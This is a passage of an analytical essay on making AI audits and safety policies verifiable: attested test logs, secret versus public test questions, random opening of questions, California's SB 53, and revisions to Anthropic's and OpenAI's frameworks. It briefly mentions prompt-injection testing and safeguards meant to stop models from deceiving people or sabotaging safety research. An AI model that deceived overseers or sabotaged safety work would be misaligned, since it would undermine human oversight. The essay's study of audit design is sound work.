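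The log may not include the pass mark. The enclave publishes a score, such as 96%, and the regulator decides elsewhere whether it is high enough. The regulator could lower the requirement from 95% to 80% for a company it wanted to help without changing any hash. Schnabl and colleagues want to tie every result to an approved version of the test, but none of their three protocols has the regulator sign the test's hash. Without that signature, a reader can't tell a test the regulator approved from one the auditor substituted afterwards.

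A change to the disclosure rule would be easier to spot, because the enclave publishes the result. If the code started releasing the model's full answers, readers would see them in the log, but by then the developer's secrets would be public.

### Publishing the test and hiding the program

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) takes the opposite approach, despite its almost identical title. It makes the test's settings and verdicts public and keeps only the program or model under test secret. The settings might be the rules a scanner applies, the time it spends feeding a program random inputs, or the instructions for an AI system that reviews code. The software that runs the test must also be open to inspection. An outsider could then compare two certificates to see exactly how the test had changed between them.

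The design works best for tests that a developer can't pass by cheating. A mathematical proof that a program never sends private data to an outside address is just as valid if the developer knew the requirement in advance. But a language model can memorise the answers to test questions. Imamura's prototype scans only Python scripts for security faults. The paper also sketches how the system could score a language model on its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Anyone could read that test's settings, so a developer could train a model on any questions they contained.

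Imamura also warns that a developer may run many tests and show only the good results. Imamura's remedy is for whoever relies on a certificate to specify the required tests beforehand. The certificates could also go into a public append-only ledger, but a developer who chooses what to submit can leave out failures there too. The system of Chantasantitam and colleagues sends the evidence to whoever requested the test, who passes it on to others, so a developer who requested its own test could also withhold failures. It is better to have the enclave publish every result itself, as Schnabl and colleagues do, but they don't address an attacker who blocks messages. A developer who controlled the enclave's connection could stop a bad score from reaching the log. The log should therefore record that a test has started before anyone knows the score, so that readers can ask about a missing result.

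### What other proposals would publish

Several other proposals for auditing AI companies or enforcing treaties between states also raise the question of how much of a test to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to examine the leading companies, much as accountants examine their finances. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) study how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026 working draft) describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres for this purpose.

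| Proposal | What the public would see | What stays confidential | Public record of changes to the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Results, hashes, enclave software | Model, test code, questions | A new hash |
| Imamura | Test settings and verdicts | Program or model | The new settings, if the developer publishes them |
| Brundage and colleagues | Summaries or redacted reports | Full reports, company secrets | Whatever the reports mention |
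| Harack and colleagues | Design of the equipment and software | Questions, models, state secrets | None for the questions |
| Baker and colleagues | Perhaps test results, if a treaty requires it | Models, data, code | Not addressed |
| Cankaya | Nothing by default | Users' data, models, business secrets | None |

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend that leading companies adopt soon, auditors see more internal information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A score in a log is therefore only a small part of what such an audit would cover, and readers could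 not tell from it, for example, whether a company was using an untested model internally.

The paper also says auditors should protect their criteria against gaming and keep their procedures transparent "wherever feasible", but it doesn't settle how to balance the two. Under its proposals, audit conclusions would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Both ideas would work better with a public history of the criteria, but none of the paper's eight recommendations calls for one. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could read the tests that the public can't.

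Baker and colleagues examine how to check compliance with a treaty, but leave open which rules would achieve its aims. They warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest limits, such as covering only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These limits restrain the inspectors without requiring them to disclose to the public what they are looking for.

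### Tests that pry

The party under test also worries about secret questions. Harack and colleagues imagine a state that uses a safety test to find out whether a rival's military AI can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The yes-or-no answer would easily fit in the last digit of a score. An audit result can therefore leak a damaging fact about a model, even though it is too short to leak the billions of numbers that make up the model itself.

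In Harack and colleagues' scheme, both states can read the test code before it runs, while the questions and the model stay hidden. This improves on Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, which also hides the code from the developer. Reading the code wouldn't expose the camouflage question, though, because that question is in the data. Harack and colleagues offer five partial remedies for hidden questions, including inspectors from neutral states and public programs that screen the secret tests.

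One remedy would also help against the political questions. The auditor first declares what the test is meant to measure, such as willingness to help with bioweapons. Somebody else then replaces a random part of the hidden questions with public ones on the declared subject and runs the test again. If the model scores 80% on the original test and 95% on the changed one, the hidden questions were either much harder than the public ones or about something else, and the auditor has to explain which. As Harack and colleagues point out, the declaration must be very precise for this to work. The comparison would also be misleading if the developer had trained its model on the public questions.

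Harack and colleagues would let human inspectors look at the material if the automatic checks left doubts. Each inspector could send out only one bit per judgment, "compliant" or "not compliant". Because people, unlike computers, can't verifiably erase what they have read, inspectors in the most sensitive cases might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

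Cankaya's system comes closest to the regulator's original program, because it can read what people typed. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic. The other state stores the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the other state picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers on its own site. The computers repeat the original computation to confirm that the record is genuine, then screen it for forbidden uses. If both checks pass, only the chosen hashes leave the group. Random sampling limits how much must be read. If 1% of the records break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

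The sealed computers can receive new screening programs at any time and apply them to old records. This helps catch cheats, because a state that hides something today can't know what next year's software will look for. It also allows a change of scope that the regulator could not make with any of its four versions. A query on political organising, written this year, could search conversations from before anyone had thought of it. The hashes would hold the operator to the data and prove that the old conversations were genuine, but they would not commit the inspectors to any particular search.

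Cankaya mentions that simple hardware could check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. A government could then refuse to sign a search that threatened its secrets, but it might willingly sign one that looked for political organisers, and the people who wrote the messages would have no say in the decision. A public log for such a system would have to state the period each search covers as well as what it looks for.

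### Opening part of a secret test

Much of what outsiders need to know about a test would not help a developer cheat. The regulator could publish the pass mark, the number of questions on each subject and the form of the result, and sign them together with the test's hash. Everyone could then see if the pass mark were lowered. An auditor who added political questions would have to list them as political or lie about them.

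The auditor could make lying risky by committing to each question separately and later opening a few. Harack and colleagues make a related proposal for the algorithms that developers use to train their models. A registry would hold a hash of each algorithm and a public judgment from an authority that had read it, and the algorithm itself might become public some years later. They also warn that states could lie to each other in sealed declarations that nobody ever opens, and suggest ideally opening some of the contents at random.

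The same method suits test questions. Suppose the auditor has labelled all 500 questions as being about bioweapons, but 50 are political. After each audit, a public lottery picks 20 questions for the auditor to open. The chance that all 20 are correctly labelled is roughly 0.9^20, or 12%, so the lottery would expose the mislabelling about 88% of the time. After each lottery, the auditor would have to replace the 20 opened questions, or 4% of the test, because developers could train on them. The auditor must not choose which questions to open, because it could then keep the political ones sealed indefinitely.

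The lottery would catch a single planted question only 4% of the time, so it offers little protection against the camouflage trick. Some bioweapons questions would be dangerous to publish even after the auditor stopped using them. If the lottery picked one, a reader with the right clearance could open it privately and announce only whether it matched its label. As with a secret blocklist, several independent readers would be better than one.

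## How rules are chosen: what no version history shows

A lottery can show whether a secret test question matches its label, but not why the auditor wanted the question in the test. Logs of rules also leave out how and why the rules were chosen. Suppose two countries each have a regulator that runs the bioweapons program, and both issue versions 1 to 4 on the same dates. In the first country, the regulator publishes every draft, hears objections from biologists and civil liberties groups, and takes a vote. In the second, a minister dictates each change to the head of the regulator by phone. Both regulators log only the text they adopt.

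### Two identical logs

Any test an outsider can run on a log depends only on what the log contains. These two logs have the same entries and dates, so any such test gives the same result for the open regulator and the obedient one. More witnesses or stronger proofs would not change this, because they only protect the entries from alteration.

The argument shows only that a record of adopted rules cannot by itself establish how a regulator chose them. A leaked email or a talkative official could still reveal the minister's calls. The two processes should also rarely produce identical logs, because an open debate would probably have stopped version 4 in most countries. Outsiders may therefore be able to learn something from patterns such as changes shortly before elections.

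Suppose version 3, with its query on political organising, takes effect in the last two months before an election that comes every four years. A regulator that paid no attention to elections would hit that window about 4% of the time. Suppose one that took a minister's orders would do so 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

new odds = old odds × (40% ÷ 4%)

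An outsider who had put the chance of a private instruction at 5% should now put it at about a third, which justifies asking questions but not accusing anyone. The 40% is a guess, and an honest regulator may have its own reasons to act before an election, when threats against candidates may increase. A minister who knows that people look for changes made close to elections can order the change at another time. In the two countries above, the pattern would also make the regulator that held open debates look exactly as suspicious as the other one.

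The timing of a rule change may reveal little about why it was made. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's AI models. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer implied the company would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* notes that the update coincided with a meeting at which the US defence secretary reportedly told the company to roll back safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. This is weak evidence of a connection because a company would struggle to write a complete new policy in response to one meeting, though the pressure may have started earlier.

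### Scope changes with no new entry

The two regulators changed their texts, but a system can also start to look for more, or reveal more, while the logged text stays the same.

| What happens | What the log still contains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials start to count unauthorised protests as "political violence" | The same query | Publishing the new reading |
| An outside supplier retrains its abuse classifier | "Count the accounts that the classifier flags" | A hash of the classifier in each entry |
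| The AI company adds voice calls to its usage records | "Search all usage records" | A logged list of data sources |
| The regulator passes its table to the police | "Release the table to the regulator" | An inspection of the regulator's files |

None of these changes bypasses the attestation, unlike the settings that Meta's hardware failed to measure, because the logged program is running exactly as published. Software can address the second and third. The sealed machine could reject any classifier or data source that the current log entry doesn't identify, so the regulator would have to log a new version before using either. The fourth is harder to address because the program can encrypt its table so that only the regulator can open it, but can't control what the regulator does afterwards.

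A private change in what a word means is the hardest kind to detect. The United States had a serious case under section 215 of the Patriot Act. As amended in 2006, the section let the government obtain business records if it had reason to think they were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. That year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began to approve orders on the theory that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were relevant, because investigators needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. Anyone could read the statute and its full amendment history, but this interpretation appeared in neither. Two senators who knew of it warned in 2011 that it would anger the public, but they weren't allowed to describe it.

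Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders in June 2013. That summer the court published its first opinion explaining the theory, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise the programme. A tamper-evident log of the statute would have recorded its text accurately throughout. A log of the court's orders, like the one AUDIT's designers proposed, would have shown that orders existed, but not that one of them covered millions of people.

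A company can also reinterpret its rules in public. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework required at that level to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and said in the model's safety report that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the original wording didn't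 look ambiguous to him.

Someone who compared versions of the framework would have found no change. Readers learned of OpenAI's interpretation because the company published it in another document when it released the model.

Anthropic's policy has had similar trouble. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the text, and conceded that the text could be read as requiring an amendment. The February 2026 version set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning and published the correction about five weeks later. Publishing the policy helped here, because outsiders could spot the ambiguity. But the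 policy also gives one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and its governance commitments don't include publishing those calls.

Programs leave less room for reinterpretation than statutes, because a computer always treats 0.9 as 0.9. But when a query is written in ordinary words, the language model or official applying it can still change how they interpret it. The regulator could limit this by logging examples with each query, such as 50 invented conversations marked "count" or "don't count". If a conversation about an unauthorised protest was marked "don't count" and officials later began counting such conversations, an auditor could point to the contradiction. The examples would constrain officials only on the kinds of cases they cover.

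### Facts that were never entries

Other facts don't appear in a version history because they aren't rules. The first country's log doesn't contain the minimum group size of 500 that the biologists suggested and the regulator rejected. Someone who knew about that option would judge the choice of 100 differently.

Even a careful change log can leave out how a rule was chosen. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. They guess that the company had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Readers can find the deletion by comparing the two versions, but they can't learn who proposed it or whether staff argued about it.

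OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of two safety teams, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. Readers can learn this procedure from the document, but not whether a given change came from a safety team or the general counsel.

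The power to appoint people is even harder to see. A minister who chooses the head of the regulator can pick someone who already thinks political organisers are dangerous, and he will write version 3 without being told to. Even a complete recording of his conversations would contain no instruction to write it.

The remaining gap is in version 1, because monitors look for scope changes by comparing each version with the one before. If the regulator had started with the text of version 4, with its threshold of 0.6, its political query and its groups of one, the log would contain no scope change. A rule-setter who expected close monitoring would have a good reason to start with a wide rule, and could even narrow it a little later and take credit for that. Anthropic's change log gives several paragraphs of reasons for some later versions, but the entry for the first, from September 2023, reads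 only "Initial version." Outsiders can judge a first version by comparing it with the rules of similar bodies, or with the law that gave the regulator its powers.

### Visible rules that nobody can contest

Even if outsiders learned all of this, they might be unable to do anything about it. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) distinguishes accountability for a system's performance, meaning whether it followed its rules, from accountability for the rules themselves. The second kind requires contestability, which means that people can dispute a rule and have some chance of changing it. Most of the cryptography in this field serves the first kind. Attestation would prove that version 3 ran exactly as the regulator logged it, but it would not help an organiser who thinks the regulator has no right to count her.

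Hicks also objects to checks that return only pass or fail, because they leave the rule unquestioned and give people little to discuss. AUDIT's proofs are open to this criticism, since they keep court orders very well hidden but reveal little when officials depart from the procedure. Hicks and colleagues proposed an alternative in which auditors can read every police request for data, and individuals can read the requests that concern them and check that the published statistics include those requests. This protects secrets less well, but it gives the people affected some evidence of their own. The bioweapons regulator could adopt the idea only with a long delay before disclosure, since early notice would warn the people it was looking for.

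The British Post Office scandal shows how much depends on the power to demand evidence. The Post Office made the managers of its local branches repay shortfalls calculated by its accounting system, Horizon, and prosecuted many of them. Courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone proved otherwise. The Post Office had a log of Horizon's known errors but did not disclose it, and no single defendant had the money or the evidence to prove that the system was faulty. The branch managers succeeded only when they sued as a group, pooled their funds and forced the Post Office to disclose more, including the log.

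Public logs have a milder form of the same problem. After the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers used their power over certificate authorities to protect their future users. But Hicks points out that nothing in the system compensated the people the false certificates had already harmed.

The later survey by Hicks collects similar criticism from outside computer science. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found little evidence that transparency holds anyone to account. In his view, it can support regulation but not replace it, because citizens don't have the time to request and analyse data. Harlan Yu and David Robinson argued that a government can publish a lot of data without changing how it works. The survey also cites a contrary finding that published information can help people get around official audits where those audits are corrupt.

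These critics are right that publication achieves little when nobody can act on it, but section 215 shows that action can also depend on publication. The court challenge that defeated the phone records programme became practical only once the public knew the programme existed.

### California's duty to give reasons

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to explain changes to their safety rules. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within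 30 days".

These frameworks govern how companies test and protect their models, not searches of private data, but the duty is close to what a log of audit rules would need. It has several gaps:

- The 30 days are a deadline for publication, not a waiting period. A company can apply a new rule for a month before anyone outside reads it.
- The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, so the company makes the first decision about whether a change needs a justification.
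- A first framework needs no justification, and the company need not mention the alternatives it rejected.
- The company may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.
- Nothing in the law requires a company to leave old versions online, let alone to put them in a tamper-evident log.

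The companies have complied in different ways. xAI (2025) published a framework at the end of December 2025, stating that it complies with the California law and that the company plans to adjust it continuously. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four dated versions, the latest from April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in a newsletter on AI risk, that update tightened the rules by adding an earlier stage at which the company starts to track a risk and by raising the security standard for models that people could misuse. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May and promises in it to publish a change log with justifications for material updates within 30 days, which matches the legal minimum.

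To comply with SB 53, Anthropic introduced a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and it continues to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The law's duty to justify changes therefore appears not to have covered the February rewrite of that policy, the best-known change of the year. Anthropic gave reasons anyway, and its policy is stricter than the statute in one respect, because it commits the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework, whose wording caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, alongside the document it now designates as its framework under California law. A company that keeps two such documents can decide which of its promises carry a legal duty to explain changes.

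Anthropic's records are the most detailed of the four, but its two accounts of the same update differ. The company's web page summarises version 2.1, from March 2025, as "minor updates". It lists a new threshold for weapons development, a finer division of another threshold, and a new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds periodically. The summary does not mention that Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of risk before its models reached the level below. That change appears in the longer change log in the policy itself. The page also offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text for several small updates, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, which changed the most.

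Outsiders can do little about a bad justification under SB 53. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework, compare it with the safety report and publish its accusation, but it could not sue the company under this law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even a successful suit would show only that a company had broken the rules it wrote for itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly, and change it when necessary.

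### Putting the decision on record

A stronger law could make the two countries' logs differ by letting the regulator adopt a text only after somebody had logged it as a proposal, together with the alternatives and the objections. The first country's log would then contain drafts, letters from biologists and a vote, while the second's would contain only a proposal and its adoption, which would look suspicious.

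The obedient regulator could respond by staging a debate. Officials would log three invented alternatives, write objections to each, and vote for the minister's choice, and the two logs would look alike again. A rule-setter who writes every entry can always imitate an honest one. But a staged debate takes more people than a phone call, and any of them may talk. If each person has a 5% chance of exposing the arrangement, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

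- 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%, for a minister and one official
- 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, for a dozen participants

The real advantage would probably be smaller, since a dozen officials who fear the same minister may all stay quiet. Legal protection would help. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation to the Attorney General.

Civil liberties groups should be able to add signed objections to the log without the regulator's permission. To fake a debate, the regulator would then have to forge a group's signature, and the group could publicly deny having signed.

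Requiring more records also gives officials a reason to avoid making them. Hicks notes in the survey that people who know others are watching may hide what they do. The staff of the first regulator might settle the difficult questions over lunch and log a tidy proposal afterwards, even if they have nothing disgraceful to hide. They could speak more freely if the log at first held only a commitment to the minutes and the text were published two years later, but the commitment would not cover conversations that nobody wrote down.

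Signed approvals are easier to require, and they identify who is responsible for a rule. But in the second country, the head of the regulator signs, not the minister. The law could require everyone who signs to declare who asked for the change. The head would then have to name the minister or make a false statement, and making a false statement is riskier than keeping quiet. SB 53 already forbids companies from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

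Published reasons may be pretexts, and the useful ones are those that somebody could show to be false. Nobody can check the regulator's reason if it says that it lowered the threshold to 0.6 "to keep pace with evolving threats", but if it says that the old threshold missed 12 of the 30 accounts that police later linked to weapons plots, an auditor with access to the records can count them. Outsiders can also compare a reason with what the rule-setter does next. Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite in a public post. Williams and Freund summarise its main justification as the claim that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. They largely accept this, but add that a company with that belief should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic's efforts, they say, seem to fall short of what its own argument calls for, though they recognise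 that the politics are difficult. This comparison doesn't prove that a reason is sincere, but it gives critics something specific to ask about.

A waiting period would let outsiders read version 4 before it revealed anything about a person. The legal scholar Laurence Diver, whose work Hicks draws on, treats delay as one of the things that make rules written in code legitimate, because people need time to understand them. The regulator will ask for an emergency exception and will sometimes need one. To keep exceptions from becoming the usual route, each could expire after two weeks unless the regulator had put the rule through the normal procedure by then. The waiting period must also apply to new interpretations of existing wording, or officials will reinterpret a query instead of amending it. But a delay gives objectors only time. In the second country, version 3 would still take effect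 the day after the month ended, even if a thousand people had objected to it.

Objections have force only if somebody other than the regulator can uphold them. A useful right to challenge would let advocacy groups sue on behalf of the people in the records, since those people usually don't know that a query covers them. The court would need the power to suspend a rule during the case. It would also have to consider whether the regulator may count political organisers at all, not only whether it ran the program it logged. If the legislature has given the regulator very broad powers, the court may find that it can count them, and the challenge will then fail however the regulator chose the rule.

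A court can make the head of the regulator hand over phone records and answer questions under oath, which no reader of a log can do. That could reveal the minister's calls in the second country. But the court would find nothing if the minister had appointed a head who did what the minister wanted without being called.
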